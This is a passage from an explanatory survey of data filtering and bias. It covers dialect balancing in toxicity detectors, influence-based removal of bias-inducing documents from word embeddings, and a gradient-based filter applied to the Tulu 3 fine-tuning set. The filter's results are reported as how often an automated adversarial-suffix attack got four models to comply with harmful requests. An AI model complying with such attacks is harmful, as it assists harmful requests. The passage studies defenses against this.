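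| 99% standard, ordinary training | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

Adding dialect examples clearly helped. The evidence for the special training methods is weaker. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the gain at 99.5 per cent to balanced sampling, but accuracy for the worst group had a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points across their ten runs, so a 6-point gain could be due to chance.

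The test was also much easier than cleaning a web corpus. When the training set was 99 per cent standard English, it contained only about 40 dialect prompts, or eight per dialect, and these were enough to make the filter almost perfect. The harmless prompts came from ordinary photo captions and the toxic ones from a collection of risky prompts, so the filter may have learned to tell the two sources apart. The same model translated both the training and test prompts, which makes them more alike than text from real speakers would be.

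The labels make a bigger difference. Each translated prompt kept the label of the standard English original, so a harmless prompt was labeled harmless in every dialect. In the tweet collections, annotators had judged the dialect text directly and often called harmless tweets offensive. Adding more tweets labeled this way would give the detector more examples of the same mistake. Balancing the data can help when a detector has seen too little of a dialect, but biased labels have to be corrected separately first.

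### Removing text by its effect on the model

All these repairs judge a text by what it says. Another approach is to estimate how each document changes the model and remove the ones that make it more biased. This could address bias that no single document contains. In the surgeons' biographies, for example, each text about a man slightly strengthens the link between surgery and men.

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) presents such a method for word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The bias score measures, for example, whether science words are closer to male words than art words are. A document's contribution to the bias is the score of an embedding trained on the whole corpus minus the score of one retrained without that document. If the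 score is 1.20 with an article and 1.19 without it, the article contributes 0.01. A contribution can also be negative, which means that deleting the document makes the embedding more biased.

Retraining once for every document would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the result with influence functions, which calculate how a model's best settings would shift if a small part of the data changed. They studied GloVe, an embedding method that learns from counts of which words appear near each other, so removing an article means subtracting its counts. A simplification let them update each word separately, and they only had to update the words in the bias test.

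*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) tests its method on a simplified version of Wikipedia and on New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. It reports that the method's predictions were very close to the results of actually removing sets of documents and retraining.

A word embedding is much simpler than a language model, and the estimates are accurate only when the developer removes a small part of the corpus. The method also relies on a bias test, instead of a detector, for the disputed judgement of what counts as bias. It finds the documents that most affect the score on one test. Because stereotype benchmarks often disagree, deleting those documents could leave the bias measured by another test unchanged or increase it.

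A related method now works on large fine-tuning sets for language models. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compare each example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights, with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers. An example whose gradient points the same way should make the model less safe, even if its text looks harmless. To save computing power, they compress the gradients and calculate them only for the last four blocks of a small model. This let them process all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set, in about an hour on eight processors.

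The researchers removed the 20 per cent of examples that were most similar to the unsafe answers and fine-tuned four models on the rest. The table shows how often an automated attack, which adds a specially chosen string of characters to a harmful request, got each model to comply. For comparison, the researchers also tried removing a random 20 per cent of the data, and removing the 20 per cent that a language model rated worst using a version of Maini and colleagues' instructions.

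| Model | All data | Random removal | Judge's removal | Gradient removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The gradient method did best on all four models and mostly preserved their general ability. The judge, which could assess only the text's content, did little better than random removal. This is good evidence that a text's effect on a model can differ from how harmful the text looks.

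But the gradient method also removes some kinds of text more than others. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it removed 18.7 per cent of all examples, including about 27 per cent of those in English (1.46 times the average rate) and between 5 and 12 per cent of those in each of the other major languages (0.26 to 0.65 times). In Aya, a multilingual collection, it removed English at 1.73 times the average rate, which would lower English from 6.7 to about 6.1 per cent of the examples.

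This pattern shows that a filter can treat languages differently without looking for offensive words, though it does not resemble the bias of toxicity detectors, since English is hardly a neglected language. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how clean Tulu 3 is. Alternatively, the unsafe answers used for comparison may have been mainly in English, in which case English examples might push the model in a similar direction whatever their content. A filter with different reference answers could disadvantage another language or a dialect.

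The removed examples also include some that don't seem unsafe, such as a greeting answered with a greeting and a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. The method measured resistance to attacks, not social bias. To use it against stereotypes, a developer would replace the unsafe reference answers with stereotyped ones, but the researchers tested only one set of reference answers. Whoever chose the new set would again be deciding what counts as bias.

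### Published flag rates and review by the people affected

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* recommends that developers release each word list with figures for how often it flags text about different groups. It also recommends that they consult members of those groups about how training data represent them, then test filters on text chosen with their help. The audit tests neither proposal, so it cannot show whether either would make models less biased.

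The DALL·E 2 case offers some indirect support for measuring flag rates. OpenAI needed only a few minutes to count words in hundreds of millions of captions, and the counts confirmed a problem that it then worked to correct. However, OpenAI first noticed the problem by comparing the outputs of two models, and it made the counts for its own use. The case shows that measurement can guide a repair, but it does not test whether publishing the figures puts useful pressure on a developer.

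Flag rates can also mislead. A developer could equalise them by deleting more text from the majority, which would restore a minority's share of the corpus without saving any of its text. The rates combine correct flags with mistakes, so the developer would also need error rates from a sample that people have checked. To measure the flag rate for a dialect, rather than for a word such as "woman", the developer first needs a more reliable way to find the text than the classifier used in the audits of C4.

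Review by the people affected could improve the labels for reclaimed slurs, which insiders and detectors rate very differently. Such review might change little for African American English, since white and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found it.

Reviewers will also disagree about what a group's interests are. The two students who read sentences for the 2026 audit marked 41 sentences about sex work for removal and 22 for keeping. Sex workers might make different choices, and might disagree with one another. To test whether consulting them helps, a developer could train one model on a corpus filtered with their labels and another on a corpus filtered with the usual labels, with the same amount of text deleted from each, and compare how the two models write about sex workers.
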